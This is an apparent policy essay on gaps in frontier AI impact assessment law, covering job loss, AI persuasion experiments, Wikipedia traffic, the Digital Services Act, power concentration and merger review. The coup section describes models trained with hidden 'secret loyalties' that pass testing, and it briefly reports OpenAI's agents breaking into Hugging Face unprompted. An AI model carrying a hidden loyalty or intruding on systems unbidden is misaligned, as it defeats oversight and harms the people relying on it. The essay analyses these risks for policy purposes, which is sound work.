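Many people would say that job losses rightly belong to labour policy. The Sixth Circuit gave an early version of this argument in the Kentucky case. It quoted Senator Henry Jackson, NEPA's chief sponsor, who had compared his bill to the Employment Act of 1946, which set a national policy on employment and created the Council of Economic Advisers. On this argument, Congress already had a statute and an institution for jobs, so it did not need to cover them in an environmental law.

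The argument is stronger for AI than it was for the Army, which knew how many posts it was cutting. A developer doesn't know which firms will buy its model, whether they will use it to replace staff or to help them, or how much new work cheaper services will create. Even with a correct forecast, the developer could do little, because governments control training, benefits and taxes. Displacement also isn't a wrong in the way a cyberattack is, because the same change that eliminates one person's job may give thousands of customers a cheaper service.

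A law could also address the wrong problem. Lambert and Schindler point out that if remote work explains much of the fall in junior hiring, better management of remote staff could reverse it, whereas a decline caused by AI would call for more drastic policies. Requiring developers to publish job-loss estimates now might make AI's effect seem precisely known when economists haven't established that AI is the cause.

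Labour policy needs early information, and developers have some that no one else does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first documented the employment gap in August 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. A developer can test months before release whether its model can complete a set of bookkeeping or customer-service tasks without help, and its usage records show which tasks people hand over entirely. Anthropic already publishes some of this information voluntarily. A law could require every large frontier developer to publish similar information, without asking them to predict how many jobs will be lost.

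The Kansas City case suggests what such a duty might achieve. The appeals court found the EIS adequate and let the move go ahead, so the jobs weren't saved. But a local resident, Robert McDowell, was able to criticize the draft and propose other plans with his own detailed costs. His proposals prompted a federal audit, which led the Air Force to change its cost figures substantially. If developers published what their models could do in particular occupations, unions and labour economists could similarly check the claims before employers had made their hiring plans.

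I think the arguments against assessment are convincing when applied to requiring developers to forecast job losses for each model, but mostly unconvincing when applied to requiring them to disclose what they have already measured.

 

Even if developers disclosed their usage records, the records would not be enough to measure job losses, because they show which tasks customers gave to a model but not whom customers decided against hiring. Someone, most plausibly the Labor Department, would have to combine the records with payroll data, and no current law assigns anyone that responsibility.

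## Persuasion, misinformation and shared knowledge

Payroll records let economists count missing jobs, but nobody keeps a comparable record of what people know. Research on AI's epistemic effects (changes in what people know, believe and can check for themselves) therefore relies on experiments and on indirect measures such as visits to websites. The effects fall into three groups:

- Deliberate persuasion, in which somebody uses a model to change other people's minds. A campaign that has a model text voters is doing this even if every message is true.
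- False content, which a model may produce because a user wanted it or simply by mistake.
- Slow changes that need no bad intent and no false statement. Writers may all start from the same suggested idea, for example, or readers may stop visiting the sources that an AI answer draws on.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026 with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The persuader was either an AI model or a human, and the researchers didn't tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, so the researchers could subtract any change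 that would have happened anyway.

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. No group of humans came close:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

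The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the issues themselves and done about eight hours of paid research. Most came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place. The coaching cut the AI's lead to 4.1 points.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

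In the fourth experiment, participants chatted with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children. They then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect on donations had disappeared.

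All of this evidence comes from laboratory studies whose participants agreed to a long conversation with a stranger and were paid for it, whereas a voter can delete a text message unread. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how often people encounter persuasion may matter more than how good each attempt is. But a campaign with a cheap model can make many attempts, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations keep the effect from fading.

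### Whether people notice false claims

In the same experiments, an automated fact-checker counted the checkable claims in each conversation, about 37 for an unconstrained AI and 12 for one held to human speed. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false.

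Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the harm depends on what AI persuasion replaces, since ordinary political advocacy is often misleading too. An AI that tells voters mostly true things might leave them better informed than a leaflet would. Hackenburg and colleagues' results provide little evidence about how much false content people get from chatbots in daily life, but they suggest that the audience can't be relied on to filter it out.

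### More uniform ideas

A tool can improve each person's work while making everybody's work more alike. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to write creative metaphors. Some wrote alone, some received ideas from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and used the AI only to help explain it. The researchers converted each metaphor into numbers representing its meaning and measured how close it was to the average of the others. A higher score means the metaphors are more alike.

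Among native speakers, the score was 0.421 without AI, 0.457 with AI ideas and 0.426 when AI helped only with the explanation. Non-native speakers' work was more varied without AI, scoring 0.398, but AI ideas raised their score to 0.451, nearly eliminating the difference between the groups. Yet independent judges rated individual writers' work as more creative when the AI had supplied the idea. Each writer therefore has a reason to accept the suggestion, and the loss of variety appears only across the group, much as each canning plant on the salmon river took an amount of water that was harmless on its own.

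This is a preprint about one small writing task, and other experiments suggest the effect depends on how people use the tool. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people who worked back and forth with an AI gradually moved away from its first suggestions and recovered much but not all of the lost variety. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety fell as more people used the same AI agent, and that giving people more varied agents helped preserve it. A developer can't measure this loss of variety by testing its model alone, because it depends on how many people use the model and what everyone else is using.

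Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a finding that scientists who adopt AI publish 67% more papers, while the range of topics studied in a field shrinks by about 5%. Scientists who adopt AI may already differ from those who don't, and the finding isn't limited to generative AI, so it is weaker evidence about chatbots than the experiments.

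### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

In May 2024 Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results in the United States. They didn't become standard in Germany or France until at least 2025. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses that delay to estimate how many readers the summaries diverted from Wikipedia. It compares about 500,000 English articles with their German versions.

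The average English article in that sample received 4,222 visits a month from search engines before the change and 3,559 afterwards, a fall of 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%. If the English articles had followed the German trend, they would have averaged about 3,764 visits, and the actual figure was 5.45% below that. A similar comparison with French gave a shortfall of 4.82%. The researchers roughly estimated that English Wikipedia was losing about 100 million visits a month.

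This effect was measured on real readers, but the method has weaknesses. If English speakers took up chatbots faster than Germans did in 2024, the estimate also includes the visits lost to chatbots. On the other hand, only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some searches, so the loss where a summary did appear was probably larger than the estimate.

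A reader who relies on an AI summary instead of visiting the source may still get a correct answer, but loses the chance to see the source, its footnotes and its disagreements. Fewer visits may also mean less money and fewer contributors for the sites that AI answers draw on. But not every source loses, since Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study that found more comments in Reddit communities after Google introduced the summaries, which often link to Reddit.

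### Beliefs under the catastrophic-risk definitions

Suppose a political party has a frontier model hold text conversations with 200,000 voters in a close election. If 1 in 100 of them switches from the rival party, those 2,000 votes change the gap between the parties by 4,000. California's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York and Illinois share, does not count this as harm, because nobody has died or lost property, party staff are supervising the model, and campaigning is legal. This would be true even if every message were false, because political lies are mostly lawful in the United States.

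The definition covers persuasion only as a means to something on its list. If an unsupervised agent talked a bank's treasurer into wiring $1.1 billion to thieves, that would be theft in a single incident, and the developer should have assessed the risk. The incidents a developer must report under SB 53 include deception, but only of the developer itself.

The frontier AI laws' definitions of catastrophic harm don't cover false content or slow changes any better. If AI summaries reduce visits to a publisher's site, the publisher loses future advertising income, which probably isn't property, and writing a summary is not conduct the laws list. The FRONTIER Act bill has the same limits. NEPA wouldn't cover these harms either, because the Three Mile Island ruling excluded changes of mind that have no physical cause.

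The EU's Code of Practice goes further, because harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess. The election campaign would qualify if it strategically distorted the beliefs of large numbers of voters. A campaign built on lies plainly does that. It is less clear that persuading people with a large number of accurate facts counts as distortion, although those facts can mislead if the model leaves out everything on the other side.

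A chatbot's errors aren't strategic, so they probably fall outside harmful manipulation. Those errors and the slow changes fall under the Code's open search for other risks, in which a signatory must consider democratic processes but may then decide that a risk is not systemic. A developer could easily argue that the risk of lost visits is not systemic because it is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities. Google's summaries were already drawing readers away from Wikipedia in 2024, with models far behind today's.

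### The Digital Services Act

The closest existing duty to assess epistemic effects is in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them.

Article 34 requires a designated service to assess the systemic risks that arise from its design, its operation and the way people use it. It must do so at least once a year, and also before it adds a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The article lists four groups of risk:

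1. the spread of illegal content
2. negative effects on fundamental rights, including media pluralism
3. negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security
4. negative effects on public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being

Article 35 then requires the service to take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks it has found, for instance by changing how it ranks results. The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but under the DSA a risk counts even if technology much simpler than an advanced AI model also poses it. For example, a social network's ranking formula can harm public debate.

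ChatGPT came under these stricter rules on August 31, 2026, when the Commission classed it as a "very large online search engine", according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (2026). OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. The new duties apply from January 2027 and include a yearly outside audit. Fines for breaches can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

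It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT the duty covers. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers questions both with and without searching the web. The designated service clearly includes looking up a candidate's voting record for a user, but it is less clear whether it includes an hour-long argument about immigration in which ChatGPT never searches. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as one of the "related systems" that Article 34 also covers. The Commission seems to want that option, since it says its investigative powers extend to related systems "where applicable" (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, 2026).

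The DSA also deals with some of the slow changes. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of citations affects publishers, because media pluralism is on the list. The DSA gives approved researchers access to data from designated services, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using that right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. A growing uniformity of ideas is harder to fit under any of the four headings, though an assessor might try to place it under civic discourse.

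But the duty applies to a service, not to a model. A company that builds a chatbot on the same OpenAI model and has 5 million EU users has no duty to assess its effect on elections. The party in the earlier example would probably connect its own software directly to a model and send the messages by phone, so the conversations would never pass through ChatGPT. OpenAI could assess ChatGPT thoroughly without considering them. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* (2026) also warns that the DSA's duties "do not map neatly" onto those in the AI Act. Designation also comes late, because a service must first reach 45 million users. ChatGPT's duty will begin more than four years after its release.

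### The free-speech objection

An American version of Articles 34 and 35 would face a serious constitutional challenge, because California has lost a similar case. The state's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required online businesses to write a report on each service that children were likely to use. The report had to consider whether its design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The business then had to plan how to reduce the risks before any child used the service.

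NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, sued. In *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the reporting requirement probably violated the First Amendment for two reasons. It made businesses state opinions on a controversial subject, and the Constitution protects the right not to speak. It also made them censor for the state, because they had to act on those opinions by keeping certain material from children. The court gave the example of a student who researches eating disorders for school and then sees more material on the subject. A company couldn't assess that risk without deciding which of the material was harmful.

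California replied that a duty to assess doesn't restrict speech, because the reports were confidential and the act did not make any business express a message or stop it from expressing one. The judges answered that forcing a business to speak is itself a restriction, even if only the government hears it. The ruling was preliminary, but the requirement was still blocked in March 2026, when the same judges lifted much of a wider injunction against the act (*NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, FindLaw).

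The law professor Eric Goldman, who had filed a brief in the case, thinks the 2024 decision casts doubt on impact assessments in privacy and AI law generally. He calls such assessments a "pro-censorship regulatory tool" in his blog post *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024). They could indeed lead to censorship. If a company had to report the risk of misinformation to a state agency, an official who disliked a chatbot's answers on vaccines or policing could ask why the report hadn't mentioned them, and the company might change the answers to avoid trouble.

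The opinion is narrower than Goldman's reading of it. The Ninth Circuit wrote that requiring businesses to measure and disclose certain other risks "might not create a problem". It contrasted the children's law with a California privacy rule that requires large companies to publish how many requests they receive to delete personal data. Such a count is factual, and courts are much more lenient about compelled commercial disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial.

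This suggests that a US duty would be safest if it required measurements but not risk reduction. A law that copied Article 35's duty to mitigate harm to public debate would raise the censorship problem directly. A duty to assess false content would be nearly as vulnerable to that objection, since the developer would have to declare what is false on disputed subjects. A requirement to publish how many readers an AI summary sends on to its sources would be the easiest to defend, because it only involves counting clicks.

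Persuasion is in between. Before release, a developer could run an experiment like Hackenburg and colleagues' and publish how many points its model moves opinion, without judging whether the new opinion is better. It would still have to choose which policy questions to test, and a company challenging the law could argue that this choice was itself controversial speech.

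## Concentration of economic and political power

A party that uses AI to win over voters still depends on those voters. AI could also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government or company needs, and everyone else's beliefs would then matter much less.

Political concentration means that a few people can decide for everybody and carry out their decisions with little help. Market concentration means that a few companies make most of the advanced chips, own most of the cloud computing or develop most of the leading models. Either can exist without the other. Five developers could compete to sell a president software to replace the civil service, and competition would only lower the price. One company could own every data centre in a country whose elections and courts still worked.

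US law requires government agencies to assess future market concentration, at least when one large company buys another. No one has to do the same for the concentration of political power, which advanced AI could cause, according to two arguments published in 2025.

### The coup argument

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research institute Forethought start from the fact that nobody seizes a country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners failed to seize power partly because elite KGB troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

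AI could become good enough to do these people's jobs. If a leader replaced them with AI systems that obeyed only the leader, nobody would be left to refuse orders. A very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup, including in an established democracy.

A plot is easier to keep together when it needs fewer people. Suppose one needs 1,000 officials, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all of them go along is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only 20 people, the chance rises to 82%. These figures are only illustrative, because real officials influence one another.

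Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways it could happen:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of government or a military commander replaces staff with AI that answers to that person instead of to the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody at an AI company trains a model to serve them while appearing to serve its customers. An army might test such a model, find nothing wrong and put it in charge of its drones.
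- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government get much better AI than anyone else has, and use it for planning, cyberattacks, persuasion or weapons design until they are strong enough to take over.

They recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties and train them to refuse to help with a coup. They also want several independent parties to have access to the best models, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that a secret loyalty in one company's model would not give whoever planted it control of the whole army. Competition between developers is some protection against a coup, though it wouldn't stop a president from buying loyal software.

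The most disputed premise is that AI will replace people instead of helping them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disagreements about AI risk, describes the opposing view that AI is too unreliable or impractical for complex, novel or physically difficult work, so skilled people will still be needed. This objection is fairly strong for occupying a city, which is all three. It is much weaker for cyberattacks, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them.

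The plotter also needs AI that reliably obeys. OpenAI didn't intend that attack, and a plotter who had replaced every subordinate with AI would have few people left to check whether the AI was still following orders. The plot might then fail, or leave the AI in control. This makes human dictatorship a less certain outcome, but the possibility of AI control is not reassuring.

### Gradual disempowerment

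Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence without anybody trying to take it. Their case rests on six claims:

1. Economies and governments broadly serve human interests today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
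3. As AI takes over that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to others, for instance when companies use economic power to change regulations.
6. If all these systems drift together, humanity could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

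The second claim matters most for governments. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, serve in its army and staff its offices, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI did most of the work, those reasons would weaken. Many political scientists similarly argue that governments funded by oil revenue can ignore their citizens more than governments that must tax them.

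This process resembles the twenty plants on the salmon river. Suppose a government has 200,000 officials in 40 equal agencies, and over ten years each agency replaces 90% of its staff with AI. Each has a good reason, such as faster permits or fewer errors, and each removes only 2.25% of the government's officials. By the end, 20,000 remain. No single agency's decision made it much easier for a president to govern without officials' consent, but together the decisions did.

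*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent causes through a single defining event. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. If so, a developer could test its model thoroughly, find that it did what users asked, and learn nothing about the combined effect of many systems.

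A heavily automated government is not by itself a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on AI or a temporary loss of control doesn't qualify. Under that definition, the change at the 40 agencies would qualify only if voters had no realistic way to reverse it.

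### Who disputes the gradual argument

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages could disappear but disputes that everyone would then lose power. Some people would still own shares, land and data centres, and the income would go to them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. A small group of owners, executives and officials would therefore probably keep power while everyone else lost it. The notes offer an explicit guess that total disempowerment in a world where AI does what its makers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

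The disagreement matters less than it first appears for comparing the laws, because most citizens end up in the same position whether everyone loses influence or a few thousand people keep it. Either outcome could happen without a deliberate seizure of power.

Two other objections, if correct, would help ordinary citizens more. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about the legal status of AI agents, argues that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes have always been backed by the state's need for its citizens. The central question in the dispute is probably whether votes alone would be enough. History offers little evidence, because no modern state has been able to do without its people's work.

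Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that gradual scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. These scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but not feedback that slows the decline, such as public anger, organized resistance or political conflict. American politics in 2026 gives this objection some support. Lau and colleagues cite a November exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

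People can oppose a concentration of power most effectively while their work is still needed. A strike by clerks who issue permits, for example, is powerful only until software issues the permits instead. Jedlička's objection is therefore strongest if people act early, which a public warning would help them do.

Another proposal is to give everyone a personal AI that represents their interests. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help only slightly, because individuals share the world with states and corporations that pursue their own goals. Those institutions would also have AI, and probably better AI.

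### Power under the AI laws

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois have no category of catastrophic harm for concentration of economic or political power. Their definitions cover harms such as deaths and property damage, but a company can hold 90% of a market, or a government can stop depending on its officials, without causing either.

A violent coup might meet the definition only by accident. Suppose a general uses AI-controlled drones to seize a capital, killing 80 people. The deaths exceed the threshold for a single incident, but if the general supervises the attack, the drones are obeying their user and none of the listed conduct has occurred. If the drones were secretly loyal to someone other than the army using them, they would be evading its control, which is listed conduct. If the government surrendered before anyone was hurt, the definition would not apply, even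 though the country had lost its democracy.

SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity is another obstacle. It would apply to the years in which a president lawfully replaced federal officials with AI, which is when a warning would be most useful. The coup itself is unlawful, so the exclusion would not apply to it.

In Europe, a signatory of the Code of Practice has to consider concentration of power but may decide that it isn't a systemic risk. Signatories must assess loss of control, but that doesn't obviously cover a coup by people, since the model would be following their instructions. The AI Act also exempts AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the systems that people staging a coup would most need.

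NEPA would not have applied to the 40 agencies' decisions to replace officials, because replacing an official does not change the physical environment. Its old cumulative-impact rule would otherwise have suited the case, because under it the agencies' decisions would have been considered together.

Most harms leave the victim some remedy, as when a defrauded pensioner sues, but concentration of political power can also remove the remedies for it. Overthrowing a government is a crime, and courts, elections and impeachment can restrain a leader who goes too far, but a successful coup can remove the courts and prosecutors who would have dealt with it.

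### Merger review

The United States has a working system for assessing market concentration in advance, and its legal test is at least as vague as anything in NEPA. Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits an acquisition whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the words "may be", the government doesn't have to wait for prices to rise before challenging an acquisition.

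The trigger for review is much more precise than the test. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing a deal worth more than roughly $130 million, as of 2026. The smaller deals above that threshold must be reported only if the companies themselves are also large enough. The companies must then wait, usually for 30 days. Either agency can extend the wait by demanding more documents, and if it objects to the deal, it can ask a court to stop it.

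Economists have made the vague test for harmful mergers easier to apply. They square each company's percentage share of a market and add up the results. If five cloud companies have 20% each, the total is 2,000. If two of them merge, one company has 40% and three have 20%, so the total rises to 2,800. Under their 2023 guidelines, the federal antitrust agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the total by more than 100, to a level above 1,800, though the companies can try to prove otherwise.

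In merger review, a government agency does the analysis, unlike under the AI laws, and most of the paperwork stays confidential, unlike under NEPA. Merger review can also stop a deal. In 2021, Nvidia was trying to buy the chip designer Arm for $40 billion, and Next INpact's *Rachat d'ARM par NVIDIA* describes British, European and American regulators looking into the bid. The FTC sued to block it that December, and Nvidia abandoned the purchase two months later.

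The Clayton Act's merger test covers only competition. If a merger gave one person great influence over a government but left every market as competitive as before, the Act would offer no ground for stopping it.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the platform where developers share AI models and data, for $12.93 billion. Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market and has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

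The Justice Department is looking into whether owning Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The inquiry became public on October 28, the date of Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

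The sum of squared market shares is little use here, because a chipmaker and a website for sharing models mostly don't compete. The worry is that Nvidia could use one business to protect the other. Developers might find that a model from Hugging Face runs smoothly on Nvidia's chips but takes days of work to run on a competitor's, so the competitor could lose customers even if its chips were just as good. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers* reports that officials are also examining how Nvidia could use the platform to harm its rivals.

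Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep supporting a range of chip, cloud and AI providers. That promise is more reliable if the government makes it a legally binding condition of the deal, since a company can otherwise change its policy after the purchase.

By early December the review had not stopped the deal. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still plan to complete it in the first half of 2027 if regulators clear it. About $11.9 billion would go to Hugging Face's shareholders and up to $1 billion to an employee retention programme. The Justice Department routinely asks companies questions about proposed mergers, and an inquiry doesn't mean it has found anything wrong.

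The case also shows how economic and political power can overlap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12 during a scandal, and the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed its directors, according to Lau and colleagues. Trump has disclosed owning Nvidia stock. Reuters found no indication that he was involved in the Justice Department's inquiry, but the department is part of his administration, and merger review can check economic power only if those who hold political power allow it to.

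### Growth without a merger

A company that grows by attracting customers has no acquisition to report. If one developer's model became so good that nearly everybody used it, the market would be as concentrated as if the developer had bought all its competitors, but nobody would have been required to assess the effect beforehand.

Companies can also get much of what a merger offers without buying a business. Mint describes a 2025 deal in which Nvidia agreed to license technology from the chip startup Groq and hire its engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* calls the same deal a $20 billion purchase. The difference matters legally because companies generally don't have to notify antitrust agencies when they hire people or take a non-exclusive licence.

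The government can still act later under Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, though not by making a better product. Justice Department investigators have asked whether Nvidia gave larger allocations of its scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. If it did, a customer might have chosen Nvidia's networking equipment to get chips it couldn't get elsewhere. But the investigation began under President Biden and is still going on, so any remedy would come years after the conduct started.

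### The EU's Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 doesn't depend on a merger or on proof of harm. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that run services other businesses need to reach customers. A company normally qualifies if it meets all of these tests:

- It has at least €7.5 billion in yearly turnover in Europe or a market value of €75 billion.
- Its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
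- The service has had that many users in each of the last three years.

Gatekeepers must then follow a fixed list of rules. For example, they may not rank their own products above competitors' in search results and must let users take their data elsewhere. Nobody has to predict what each company would do without the rules, because legislators already made that prediction for all companies of this size.

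The act covers cloud computing, but its thresholds fit cloud companies badly because a bank that rents computing power counts as one business customer, even if millions of people use the bank's app. In November 2025, the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure should count as gatekeepers despite not meeting the thresholds, and it aimed to finish both in about a year. It also began to examine whether the act's rules suit cloud computing.

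AI models are not on the list, so the act applies to them mainly through listed services such as search engines, virtual assistants and operating systems. In January 2026 the Commission began setting out how Google must open Android features to competing AI services and share search data with other companies. A chatbot that searches the web might eventually qualify as a search engine itself, but people might already have settled on it by the time it had met the user thresholds for three years.

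Selling chips isn't on the list either, so the act would not make Nvidia a gatekeeper for its main business. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned purchases of other digital companies, including ones too small for ordinary merger review, but under the act the notice alone doesn't let the Commission block a purchase.

### Whether broad rules favour large firms

Many critics of AI regulation argue that a broad duty to assess effects would itself concentrate the market. An assessment costs about the same for a small company as for a large one. A $5 million study would take 1% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year and 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. That difference grows as a law covers more effects.

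Privacy law offers some evidence that regulation can concentrate a market. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites around the time the EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation in 2018. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, largely because websites kept the services of Google and Facebook. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

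The privacy regulation applied to companies of every size, whereas SB 53 requires assessments only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If a wider assessment kept that threshold, a startup below it wouldn't have to pay for one. The startup might pay more as it grew, and a company earning $490 million would have some reason to stay below the threshold, but that is a much smaller problem than a cost that every new company has to bear.

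The behaviour of large companies is mixed evidence on whether AI regulation mainly protects them. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* describes a July 2026 letter in which 25 companies, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, urged the US government not to limit open-weight models unduly, arguing that these models, which anyone can download and modify, foster competition. If regulation mainly protected large companies, fewer of them would probably resist it. But Nvidia's chief executive promoted the letter, and Nvidia sells chips to the people who run such models, so the signatories' interests don't settle what is good for competition. The industry was also divided over SB 53.

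The objection is strongest against rules that decide who may build advanced AI, such as a licence that only a few companies could afford. Such a rule would also create the exclusive access that worries Davidson and his co-authors, and officials who controlled the licences could favour companies loyal to them. A duty to publish an assessment leaves everyone free to compete, though open-weight developers would find the assessment harder to write because they can't see what people do with a model after downloading it.

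## Proposals for broader impact assessment of frontier AI

Long before ChatGPT came out, researchers proposed impact assessments for computer systems, some based on NEPA. They were thinking of cameras and software that makes one kind of decision, so their ideas may not suit a model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus.

### Proposals from before ChatGPT

In 2015 Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, compared mass surveillance to pollution. A shopping centre that tracks every visitor's phone keeps the profit, while the visitors lose privacy. Froomkin proposed that companies and government agencies should publish a "privacy impact notice", an updated version of the EIS, before conducting mass surveillance in or through public spaces, including online ones such as Facebook. The notices would have covered only privacy, but if privacy loss is treated as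 pollution, small losses count when they affect many people.

In 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, proposed "algorithmic impact assessments" for public agencies that used automated decision systems, such as software that flags benefit claims as possible fraud. Before acquiring a system, an agency would tell the public about it, assess its effects on fairness, justice and bias, and invite comments. Outside researchers could examine the system, and people it had harmed could challenge it. An agency that replaced its permit officers with software would have had to assess the effects on applicants, but probably not the effect on a president's dependence on officials.

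Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, considered in 2021 what such assessments would achieve if a law imposed them on private firms. He thought their goals were to make firms consider social harms early enough to change their designs and to create records from which regulators could learn. He doubted that firms would change their designs, because only the firm knows its system well, and a firm that wants profits and fears lawsuits will use that knowledge to do less than the law intends. He was more hopeful about the records, which can be useful even if firms comply imperfectly.

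His distinction matters for frontier AI. An assessment is unlikely to persuade a developer to make its model worse at bookkeeping, because customers are paying for that ability, but economists could use published test results even if the developer were not persuaded.

### Colorado's AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly came closest to putting the idea into American law with *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). The bill applied to businesses that used AI as a substantial factor in decisions about people's education, jobs, loans, health care, housing, insurance, or government or legal services. They had to complete an impact assessment of the system, repeat it at least once a year, and redo it within 90 days of a major modification.

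The assessment had to describe the system's purpose, benefits, data, performance and monitoring, but discrimination was the only harm the business had to analyse. In the earlier example, a lender's model wrongly rejects 2% of sound applicants. The lender would have had to consider whether those errors fell more heavily on older applicants, for instance, but not whether 2% was too many or whether the other lenders were rejecting the same people.

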